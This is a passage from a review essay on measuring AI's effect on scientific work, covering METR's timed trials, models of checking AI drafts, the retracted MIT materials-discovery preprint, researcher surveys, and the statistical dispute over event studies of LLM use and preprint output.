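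Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves a tenth of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI can finish in two hours each. If she submits only the eight short ones, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. That figure may also be misleading, because without AI she might have decided the two long tasks weren't worth 40 hours and skipped them. In that case, she would never have worked most of the hours "saved".

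In May, METR (2026) applied this reasoning to an estimate from chatbot transcripts that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard economic formula multiplies the logarithm of the speed-up by the affected share of work, roughly 11%, which gives an output gain of only about 17%. METR thinks even 17% is probably too high, because the 80% saving comes from the particular requests people made to Claude, whereas the formula applies it to whole groups of tasks.

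METR (2026) also estimated the speedup from AI without a control group. An LLM read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. By these estimates, the staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used the agent. The method provides no way to check whether the LLM's estimates are right.

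A pilot from the end of November avoids both problems by giving everyone AI and the same task, so nobody had a reason to refuse or a way to hold back a task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that adapts a language model to new data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measures the gain from a newer model, however, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with none. METR also chose a task whose result a computer can time, and most research output is harder to score.

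### Why a clock rewards not checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that completion time is the wrong thing to measure. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, a task that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off unchecked after six minutes. The second analyst looks far more productive, but has only left somebody else to find the two errors.

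Lijo proposes that experiments report both the time saved and the number of extra errors that get through, then calculate how long each error would have to take to fix to cancel out the time saved. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, the threshold is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. The tool saves time overall if each extra error takes less than that to fix.

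He applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen because the AI of the time handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% got it right. A trial that measured only time would have found a saving of 11.5 minutes, or 30%. But the consultants with AI also gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the AI was worth using only if somebody could undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

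In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error in an AI draft rises quickly at first and then more slowly as a person keeps checking. If the average time to find an error is five minutes, then five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. Suppose that fixing an error takes ten minutes and missing one wastes 600 minutes. When the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, the best choice is to check each draft for about 12 minutes. When it gets 1% wrong, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error, because a careful worker checks for less time when the AI is more accurate. A better AI makes the work more accurate only once its error rate drops below 0.85%.

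If the worker believes that the AI is wrong 1% of the time when the true rate is 10%, she saves herself about 12 minutes per draft, but errors get through ten times as often. The extra errors waste an average of 46 minutes per draft, so everyone together loses about 34 minutes. To be 95% confident that the AI is good enough to leave unchecked, she would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

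Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs with nine figures each. When he told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the real share was 30%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief than when he told it the truth, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, which is not quite what the model predicts. The experiment used a single AI model whose instructions stated the cost of an error, so it is weak evidence about people. Researchers rarely know the consequences of a missed error, which often fall on a referee or a later reader.

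The METR trial is less exposed to this problem than most, because other programmers usually reviewed the finished code and the recorded times included later corrections. METR also published a record of every task, which allowed Lijo to reproduce the 19% figure exactly and show how much the result depends on the method of calculation. The 19% is the increase for a typical task, while total hours rose by 24% because times varied more when developers used AI. With a method better suited to so few developers, the confidence interval just includes zero.

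The same records show very little about how often AI helped. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the experiment can compare averages but not individual tasks. If half the tasks in each group took one hour and half took two, AI may have changed nothing, or it may have turned every two-hour task into a one-hour task and every one-hour task into a two-hour task, in which case it helped on half of them. Lijo calculates that, in METR's data, AI could have helped on anything from 3% to 82% of tasks.

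### Learning research skills

Checking takes skill as well as time, and an experiment that ends when the task does can't show whether people are losing that skill. The best evidence so far comes from students. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, programming learners' understanding depended on how they used an LLM. Bastani and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning in high-school mathematics.

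Neither result applies directly to doctoral students, who spend years learning to tell a sound analysis from a flawed one. A convincing trial would have to give students different amounts of AI help for months, then ask them to find mistakes in an unfamiliar analysis without it. Recruitment would be harder than it was for METR, because few students would agree to go without AI while their competitors use it.

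### The materials laboratory

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a preprint that seemed to measure AI's effect on discovery itself, which the other experiments do not. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, wrote that a large American firm had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The firm had supposedly introduced it to teams in random order, in three waves from May 2022. He claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product prototypes using the new materials rose by 17%.

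The paper also claimed that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists, while the bottom third saw little benefit, because the best scientists could tell promising suggestions from false leads. This fitted an argument that economists already found plausible, that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier. In the paper, 82% of the scientists reported enjoying their work less.

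Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists whom the paper thanks, came to doubt it and took their concerns to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author, who is no longer at the university, had not done so. Privacy law and MIT's own rules kept it from publishing the outcome of the review, so the public doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

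By then a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress (March 2025) and the European Central Bank (April 2025) had cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, and *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* had covered it. Acemoglu and Autor wrote that researchers on AI and science were already discussing it extensively, although no refereed journal had published it, and that nobody should rely on its findings. Those findings include both the 44% figure and the claim that AI helps the strongest scientists most.

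Random assignment would have ruled out the usual explanation for such results, that better scientists choose to use AI, and this made the paper unusually persuasive. But Toner-Rodgers never named the firm, so readers had to trust that the experiment had taken place and could not check with the laboratory. By contrast, Lijo could recompute METR's result from the records METR had published.

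## Surveys and employment data on researchers' work

Each of the randomised experiments tested one tool or one kind of task. Surveys can cover a researcher's whole working week, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The most widely quoted figures come from two scientific publishers. Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries in 2024, and The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* gives results for the first 1,043 to reply. In 2025, Wiley repeated the survey with about 2,400 researchers, and Elsevier surveyed about 3,200. Evans (2026) presents Elsevier's results for the company in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*. Academics have run smaller surveys of particular fields. Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) received answers from 457 researchers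 who had published in leading software engineering venues, and report them in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley, 2024 | 1,043 | Using AI in research | 45% |
| Wiley, 2025 | about 2,400 | Using AI in research | 62% |
| Elsevier, 2025 | about 3,200 | Having used AI tools for work | 58% |
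| Trinkenreich and colleagues, June to September 2025 | 457 | Having used generative AI for research | 74% |

Elsevier's wording would include someone who had used a chatbot only to prepare a lecture. Among the software engineering researchers, 11% used AI only outside research. Leaving out the people who skipped the question would have raised Trinkenreich and colleagues' figure from 74% to 82%.

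Researchers' use of AI has clearly grown. Wiley's surveys show a rise of 17 points in a year, which is much too large to be chance, although the respondents were different and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer. Elsevier gives its own figure for the year before as 37%, while Cursor's *Elsevier reports* gives it as 34%. Concern has grown too. In Wiley's earlier survey, 51% were concerned about inaccurate results, and Academica's *What is the cost of using AI to save researchers time* notes that the later survey found more concern about errors.

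Both publishers have a commercial interest in AI. Elsevier sells AI research assistants such as Scopus AI, and Wiley licenses its content to AI developers. But their usage figures are close to independent ones. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative survey in which 65% of academic scientists used AI tools in their research at least some of the time. The commercial interest is easier to see in the questions the publishers asked. Elsevier reports that 59% of researchers would trust AI tools more if the tools cited references automatically, and 54% would if developers trained them on peer-reviewed content. Elsevier is better placed than most companies to sell a tool with these features.

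Elsevier also reports that 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies, 41% to draft grant proposals and 38% to write papers. These can't be percentages of the whole sample, because only 58% had used AI at all. If they are percentages of AI users, about 35% of the sample used AI to find and summarise studies and about 22% used it to write papers.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 contain LLM-assisted text. The gap between this and the survey's 22% may be partly because a paper usually has several authors. If seven people worked on the text and each independently had a 22% chance of using an LLM, 82% of papers would contain some LLM text. With only two or three people writing, the share would be 39% to 53%, so researchers may also be under-reporting their use, or use may have spread quickly in the months after the survey.

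Younger researchers use AI more. Among the software engineering researchers, 86% of those early in their careers used it for research, compared with 66% of the most senior. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write code and also found the highest adoption among students and less experienced programmers.

Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed answers from 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and medicine who chose to take part in a survey by the journal *Nature*. The most common attitude was to accept AI for following and summarising the literature but resist it for writing articles, analysing data and designing experiments. Yet when software engineering researchers described how they used AI, writing and reporting made up 39% of the examples, more than any other category. Many of those examples were corrections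 to grammar or clarity, which a student who objects to AI "writing a research article" might well accept.

Laboratory work has changed less. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field. Five used AI daily, three used it little or not at all, and most of the use was at a computer. A biologist who asks a chatbot to explain a manual counts as an AI user in a survey, but her experiments may take as long as before.

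People also adopt AI for reasons other than its usefulness. More than half of the software engineering researchers felt pressure to use it, and 58% felt pressure to connect their research to it in order to stay relevant or win funding.

### Time spent checking

In Elsevier's survey, 58% said AI already saved them time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in science: Early insights* that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

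Office workers may lose more of the time AI saves them. According to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, people in one survey saved about 11 hours a week with AI but spent more than six checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours doesn't already account for that work, the net saving is less than five hours. Two people with the same net saving could therefore report different figures, depending on whether they subtracted the time spent on checking and corrections.

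Castellacci and colleagues describe a model by Grafström in which AI probably increases researchers' total workload. In the model, AI takes over some academic tasks but creates others, such as verification and compliance, and employers and funders expect more output once AI help is standard. Castellacci and colleagues add that AI may reduce workloads where the pressure to publish is weaker.

Researchers may spend little time checking AI output because the tool is reliable or because they neglect to check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, studied 527 written accounts from the survey of scientists who write code. Each respondent described one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. In 52.8% of accounts, respondents had run the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

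Code can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. If a weather station records a missing temperature as −999, a script that treats this as a real reading will run without errors and return an average that is far too low. An automated test, which compares the script's output with a known answer, would catch the error, and so would a scientist who plotted the data. O'Brien and her co-authors counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent mentioned something like a test suite. The 3% therefore measures formal testing and leaves out much of the informal checking that scientists do.

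Respondents' confidence in their checking had no reliable link to the checks they described and depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than their own ability to do the task, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. In the wider survey, the best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code a person accepted at once. People who made little use of practices such as testing and code review also felt more productive. This is the pattern Lijo warns about, in which a worker who overrates the AI saves time and passes the errors on. The survey can't confirm that this happened, because nobody examined the code.

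### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, about how AI affected the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

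The time AI saves on tasks can differ from the value it adds because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of three days, but the display may be only mildly useful and something they would have skipped without AI. METR therefore asked respondents how long it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. Answers to the two questions were moderately correlated.

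METR gives several reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that earlier self-reports had been wrong. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who gained most from AI may have been most likely to reply. METR removed 10 of 359 respondents for erratic answers, but consistent answers can also be inaccurate.

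Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is close to the speedup that developers in METR's timed trial believed they were getting at about the same time, when AI had actually slowed them down. The comparison is imperfect because the developers were working on code they knew extremely well, unlike many of the survey's respondents. AI has also improved a lot since then, so the 2026 answers may be nearer the truth. The developers' error shouldn't be subtracted from those answers, though, because it concerned time rather than value and came from a different group of people.

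Even an accurate figure for time saved would not measure how much more people produce. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers in general, found a correlation of 0.008, practically zero, between the time people said they saved and the change they reported in their output. Some people may use the saved time for other work or for rest. Time saved and output were both self-reported, and random errors in either would make any real link look weaker.

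### Output, effort and quality

Among the software engineering researchers who used AI for research, 73% agreed that it speeds up writing manuscripts and 91% agreed that it helps non-native English speakers. But only 12% considered the tools reliable for research.

Many thought using AI well takes work. One wrote that sensible use "requires a lot of effort" and that many researchers are unwilling or unable to make it. Another had refereed a paper whose authors apologised for errors that AI had introduced while polishing the text. A third said of the field's recent literature, "I cannot decide whether I trust the research anymore". If readers have to check claims they used to accept, some of the time authors save becomes extra work for everyone who builds on their papers.

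AI can make research more accessible to people with weak English or little programming experience, but running the newest models on large collections of software is expensive. Trinkenreich and colleagues worry that referees could make access more unequal by demanding experiments with the latest models, which poorer groups can't afford.

These comments show what the disagreements are about, but not how common each view is. Only 63 of the 457 respondents used the final comment box, and people with strong opinions are more likely to comment. Software engineering researchers also study these tools as part of their job, so they may know the weaknesses better than most scientists.

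### Research jobs

Much of what scientists use AI for is work that junior colleagues often do. In the accounts that O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty could classify, 76% of the tasks were data handling, plotting, debugging, scientific computing or statistics. One software engineering researcher predicted that colleagues would need "less low-level support from undergraduates and graduate students", because teaching a student would take longer than doing the work with AI.

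NCSES counted record numbers of doctoral students and postdocs in 2024, with no such decline, but the data may be too early to show one. Agents that can finish several hours of work unaided arrived later, and total headcount responds slowly to changes in hiring, since a student admitted in 2021 may still be enrolled in 2024. The number of postdocs had also been growing for decades, so the record isn't evidence that AI increased demand for them.

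Later employment figures will be hard to interpret because two US policy changes in 2025 could also reduce hiring, even in laboratories that don't use AI. The government cancelled thousands of research grants, and in September it set a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which universities use to employ some foreign postdocs.

Comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI, in countries with and without the cuts, could help isolate AI's effect. Suppose that American advertisements for research assistants who mainly write code fell by 30% and those for assistants who mainly work at the bench fell by 20%, while in a country with stable funding coding advertisements fell by 8% and bench advertisements did not fall. The fall in American bench jobs would then probably reflect funding and visas, and the additional fall of 8 to 10 points in coding jobs would be a rough estimate of AI's effect.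 The estimate would be wrong if the American government had cut computational research more than laboratory research.

The causes also affect each other. A professor who loses a grant and can no longer pay an assistant may use AI instead. Castellacci and colleagues also fear the reverse, that governments may decide research needs less money if academics advertise how much of their work AI can do. They argue that research budgets are easy to cut because it is hard to trace any particular benefit to them.

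AI can also create jobs, as Cavalli found for biologists after AlphaFold's release. But AlphaFold is one prediction tool in one field, and it increased the amount of laboratory work worth doing. An LLM that writes analysis code may not increase demand for people who write such code.

### Who does what in a team

Contribution statements, in which authors list who did what, are a less direct source. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. From 2023 onwards, fewer co-authors shared a task than expected from the 2018 to 2021 trends, especially in developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Each person also covered a narrower range of tasks. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar narrowing.

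The change is small, roughly 0.6 fewer assignments of a person to a task per paper in a team of about seven. It appeared mainly in teams whose members had never worked together, while established teams changed little. This is what one would expect if AI let people do more alone but habits were slow to change.

Some of the pattern could be due to chance. Bianchini and Coroama tested eight measures in each of 21 fields, and 33 of the 168 results departed from the earlier trend at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce perhaps 8 to 14, depending on how the tests overlap. Medicine departed from the trend on all eight measures and economics on six, while business and the health professions departed on none.

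The data also do not show that LLMs were responsible. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and the earlier trend includes two years of the pandemic. Bianchini and Coroama did not observe who used AI, and they left differences by seniority to future research. Their result is equally consistent with juniors losing tasks and with professors withdrawing from work that juniors now do alone.

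### Training

Castellacci and colleagues argue that a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, whereas an LLM can take over writing, reading, coding and analysis, which are most of what a doctoral student does for several years. They are answering an objection they take seriously, that people have worried about every new tool, yet calculators did not end mathematical reasoning and statistical software did not end judgement about data.

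Castellacci and colleagues draw on the psychologists Bjork and Bjork, who argue that some difficulties help people learn. A student who spends a week finding out why her regression gives a nonsensical answer learns to recognise such results later, in someone else's analysis or an AI's. If an LLM fixes the code in a minute, she has a better result that week but may miss the lesson. Experiments on learners, like those by Lehmann and colleagues, suggest that asking the AI for explanations avoids much of this loss. But a student with a deadline has good reason to ask for the answer, so Castellacci and colleagues want supervisors to give explicit guidance on how to use the tools.

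Researchers who took part in the surveys also worry about damage to the training of new researchers, though few raised it unprompted. Nine of the software engineering researchers mentioned it. One said that AI is a great helper "if and only if you already have a fundamental understanding". Trinkenreich and colleagues recommend that graduate programmes reserve some work for students to do without AI. In Elsevier's survey, 45% of researchers felt undertrained in using AI.

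Bianchini and Coroama see a further risk in working alone. They think the lasting value of a team may be what people learn by arguing about which problems matter. A doctoral student who can get ideas, code and criticism from an LLM has less need of a collaborator and fewer chances to develop that judgement.

### Authorship and credit

Journals generally let only people be authors, since an author has to answer for the work. AI companies follow this convention less consistently. OpenAI is the only listed author of its paper on the unit distance problem, so readers can't tell from the author list what any person contributed.

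Most contribution statements use CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as software, supervision and writing. It has no way to record AI involvement. Bianchini and Coroama propose adding a score for each role, from 0 for no AI involvement to 5 for work that AI did largely by itself. In the form for their own study, they reported that AI did much of the software, data curation and visualisation, and had no part in supervision or obtaining funds. They kept responsibility for everything.

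Such a record would let a hiring committee distinguish someone who designed a study and had AI draw the charts from someone who had AI design the study. It would also give researchers better data on AI use than the date of ChatGPT's release. But authors would score themselves, and the penalty that already discourages them from disclosing AI use would encourage them to keep the scores low. Castellacci and colleagues point out that recommendation letters also become less informative if professors use AI to write them, which would make it harder for committees to judge a young researcher whose papers they can't interpret.

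## Publication records: output, careers and range of topics

Publication records cover millions of papers over several decades and don't depend on what researchers remember or are willing to admit. But they don't record AI use, so anyone who studies them has to infer it from the papers themselves. Prolific authors have more papers in which AI use could be detected, and that alone can make AI users look more productive than other researchers.

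### Before and after the first flagged paper

In an event study, analysts line people up by the date of an event instead of by the calendar. If one researcher started using an LLM in March 2023 and another in January 2024, both of those months count as month 0, the months after them as month 1, and so on. Analysts compare average output in each month with output in a reference month, usually the one just before the event. They then do the same for people who did not adopt the tool and divide the adopters' proportional change by the non-adopters' change, which removes any trend that affects everyone. If adopters go from 1.0 to 1.4 papers a month while the others go from 1.0 to 1.1, the ratio is 1.4/1.1, an estimated rise of about 27%.

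This figure measures the tool's effect only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison group. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts compare the two groups in the months before the event. If adopters were already pulling ahead, the assumption is doubtful.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is an event study of LLM use based on 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a repository for the social sciences, law and the humanities. Kusumegi and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts and dated each author's adoption to their first abstract whose estimated LLM share passed a threshold. They excluded the core AI subfields, which were growing rapidly for other reasons.

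After adoption, authors' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had no flagged paper. Kusumegi and colleagues expected the largest gains among people writing in a second language, so they guessed each author's background from names and institutions. Output rose by 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

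Kusumegi and colleagues warned that they had not identified a causal effect, and that the date of adoption might depend on how much a person was publishing. The second warning became the subject of a dispute.

### How the dating rule creates a rise

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that dating researchers' adoption of LLMs from their first flagged paper produces an apparent rise in output even when LLMs have no effect.

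Suppose a researcher posts an average of one paper a month, at random times, and her habits never change. The detector wrongly flags 30% of her papers at random, so she posts an average of 0.3 flagged and 0.7 unflagged papers a month. The month before her first flagged paper can contain only unflagged papers, so it averages 0.7. After the first flag, the average returns to 1.0. An event study that uses the month before as its reference will therefore show a 43% rise in output, from 0.7 to 1.0.

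Output in the month of the first flag is distorted in the opposite direction. A month with one paper has a 30% chance of containing a flagged paper, while a month with four has a 76% chance, so the rule tends to pick out busy months. In the example, the month of the first flag averages 1.86 papers. The main figure in *Science* omits this month. Renault and colleagues ran the published code with the month included and found a sharp spike.

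The same reasoning gives a general formula. If a researcher averages μ papers a month and the detector flags each paper with probability p, the month before the first flag averages μ(1 − p) papers and later months average μ. Event studies of this kind report the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is

ln(μ / μ(1 − p)) = −ln(1 − p).

The researcher's rate of output cancels out, so the size of the spurious effect depends only on how often the detector flags papers. The effect is 0.36 when the detector flags 30% of papers and 0.11 when it flags 10%. Even a perfect detector would not remove it, because it would pick out the first LLM-assisted paper in the same way. Adding a comparison group of authors who never have a flagged paper doesn't remove it either, because they average 0.7 papers a month both before and after, so dividing by their unchanged output leaves the 43% increase as it was.

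Renault and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 simulations of 100,000 authors whose underlying output never changed. The event study found a statistically significant rise in 99.8% of tests when the first flag set the date, but in 4.9% when the date was random, about the rate expected by chance.

They then rebuilt the arXiv study from public records and replaced the detector with rules unrelated to LLM use. The random-flag row averages three runs, in which they flagged 10%, 20% and 30% of papers at random.

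| What set the date of "adoption" | Average coefficient afterwards | Equivalent rise |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector, 2022 to 2024 | 0.36 | 43% |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| LLM detector, 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

The three random runs gave 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44. Each is somewhat higher than the formula predicts, probably because researchers post papers in bursts rather than at a steady rate. The pre-ChatGPT result is the cleanest of these tests, since no LLM could have raised anyone's output in 2020. It is also the smallest, at less than a third of the main estimate, because the detector flagged fewer papers from that period.

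Renault and colleagues argue that output would appear to rise after the first flag whether or not LLMs helped, so the rise does not by itself show that they did. They do not claim that LLMs have no effect on output, and they do not try to work out how much of the original estimate is spurious. *PNAS* has since published the critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

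Other fields have met similar problems. People's earnings often dip just before they enrol in job training, so the recovery afterwards looks like a benefit of the training. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, found a similar problem on a scale of minutes. People search the web more after a chatbot answers them, but 76% of that increase also appeared after comparable busy moments without a chatbot answer.

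### What remains after correction

The original team replied in August. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the dating rule creates a spurious rise but argue that the rise is too small to explain their results.

They first question the placebos. If LLMs doubled a researcher's output from mid-2023, a random flag would probably land on one of her more productive months, so the placebo would pick up part of a real increase. Authors whom the detector counted as adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo adopters as chance would predict. This is a fair objection to the random flags and the keywords, but it does not apply to the simulations or the pre-ChatGPT test, where there was no real effect to pick up.

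Kusumegi and colleagues' stronger point is that two of the three random runs flagged more papers than their detector did. Those runs flagged 20% and 30% of papers, while the detector flagged 14.7% at the looser threshold and 5.4% at the stricter one. When they set random flags to the detector's rate, the detector's estimate was still higher than the random one, by 0.119 (about 13%) at the looser threshold and 0.183 (about 20%) at the stricter one.

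They also tried designs that avoid the distorted reference month. One identifies adopters from their 2023 papers but compares output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, so the months used to identify adopters are not the months compared. Another adds to the comparison group authors whose first flagged paper comes later. Like the adopters, these authors had no flagged paper up to the date in question but could have one afterwards, so their output shows the same spurious jump, which cancels out in the comparison.

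| Design | Rise in output | Same design before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Detector compared with random flags at the same rate | 13% to 20% | not reported |
| Adopters of 2023, early 2024 compared with early 2022 | 17% to 25% | −0.9% to 0% |
| Comparison group includes later adopters | 7% | no clear effect |

The second design has no comparison group, so it counts any general growth in posting between 2022 and 2024 as an effect of LLMs. The third probably underestimates any increase in output from LLMs, because some of the comparison authors start using them during the period. In a fourth design, authors whose papers had higher LLM scores in one quarter posted more papers in the next. A fifth flagged the same small share of papers in different ways. Output rose more after the papers with the highest LLM scores than after those with the lowest, by 15.3% when 0.2% of papers were flagged.

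The corrected estimates therefore run from about 7% to 25%, compared with the original 36.2% on arXiv. The association is probably real but much smaller than first reported, and LLMs may not be the cause. A professor who wins a grant and hires two students may write more and also start using new tools, and no choice of reference month can separate the effect of the tools from that of the grant and the new students. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim and defend only the direction of the association, not its size. In simulations by Iannelli and Ai, placebo tests often failed to detect a badly biased comparison, so a clean result before ChatGPT is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias.

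The larger gains for authors with Asian names need the same correction, but the reply does not re-estimate them. The spurious rise grows with the share of papers the detector flags. If it flagged 25% of papers by second-language writers and 10% of papers by native speakers, the dating rule alone would produce rises of 33% and 11%. LLMs may well help second-language writers more, but the original comparison can't show how much more.

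### Journal articles in the social sciences

More preprints do not necessarily mean more work that passes peer review. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, by Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), examines journal articles instead. Its latest version, from October 2026, follows 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences up to 2025. Filimonovic and colleagues identified words whose frequency had at least tripled since 2021 and classified researchers as AI-assisted if those words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before it. They then matched each AI-assisted researcher with one who had a similar record up to 2022 but whose use of these words had not risen.

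AI-assisted authors published 19% more articles than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average prestige of their journals rose by only about 1%. Gains in output were larger in countries whose languages are distant from English (97% in 2025) than in native English-speaking countries (57%), and larger for early-career researchers (82%) than for senior ones (64%).

This design has no first-flag date, so Renault and colleagues' formula does not apply to it. But it still classifies authors by text they published in the same years in which it measures their output. The average author in the sample published 0.64 articles in 2022, or about two in three years. Suppose that authors keep publishing at that rate, that none of them used the marker words before, and that one article in five now contains such a word, regardless of who wrote it. Among those who publish at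 all, authors with at least one such article will average 2.8 articles over three years and authors with none will average 2.0. This is a 40% gap even if AI has no effect on output. The marker words also became more common every year, so a 2025 article was more likely than a 2023 one to put its author in the AI-assisted group. The spurious gap would therefore widen over time, as the reported one does.

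Filimonovic and colleagues tried several alternative definitions, which gave 2025 estimates between 52% and 88%. The estimate fell to 52% when they classified authors only by articles written alone. These checks make it less likely that co-authors' writing explains the result, but authors who publish more still have more chances to use a marker word.

This problem affects the finding on journals less, because an average doesn't automatically rise with the number of articles. If the extra articles had been much weaker than the rest, the average prestige of the journals should have fallen, but it did not. Authors' best placements of the year improved by 5% in 2025, and their worst fell by 3%. Publishing more articles widens the range of placements in both directions, and when Filimonovic and colleagues compared authors with equal numbers of articles, only the improvement in best placements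 remained clear.

### When complex prose stops being a good sign

In their *Science* paper, Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether sophisticated writing is still a sign of good research. They scored the difficulty of each text with the Flesch formula, which combines sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

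More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The pattern was the same on all three servers, and it also appeared when the study measured syllables per word, participial clauses or promotional language. Referees' scores followed the same pattern in a further check of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, with about 28,000 referee reports. This check could include rejected papers because ICLR releases their reviews too.

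The reversal has several possible explanations. Kusumegi and colleagues interpret it as a sign that LLMs let authors with weak results write impressive prose. Referees may also dislike prose that sounds like an LLM and mark it down, however good the research is. Or the reversal may reflect heavy LLM use more than complexity itself, since an author who only corrected her grammar would keep her own sentences, while one who had the whole abstract generated would end up with longer words. Whichever explanation is right, the correlation does not show that using an LLM made a given paper worse.

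The publication measure has limits, since a preprint from spring 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review by June. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and the field, but papers published that fast are an unusual group. LLMs were also much weaker then than they are now, and the style of their text has changed since.

Editors can't easily use the result to screen papers, because they would need to know whether an LLM helped write a paper to tell whether its complex prose is a good or a bad sign. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on the reputation of authors and universities. Researchers with weak English would then lose much of what they had gained from easier writing.

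### Scientists who use AI methods

The studies discussed so far search papers for wording typical of LLMs. Hao, Xu and colleagues instead looked for the use of AI in the research itself, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They covered 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

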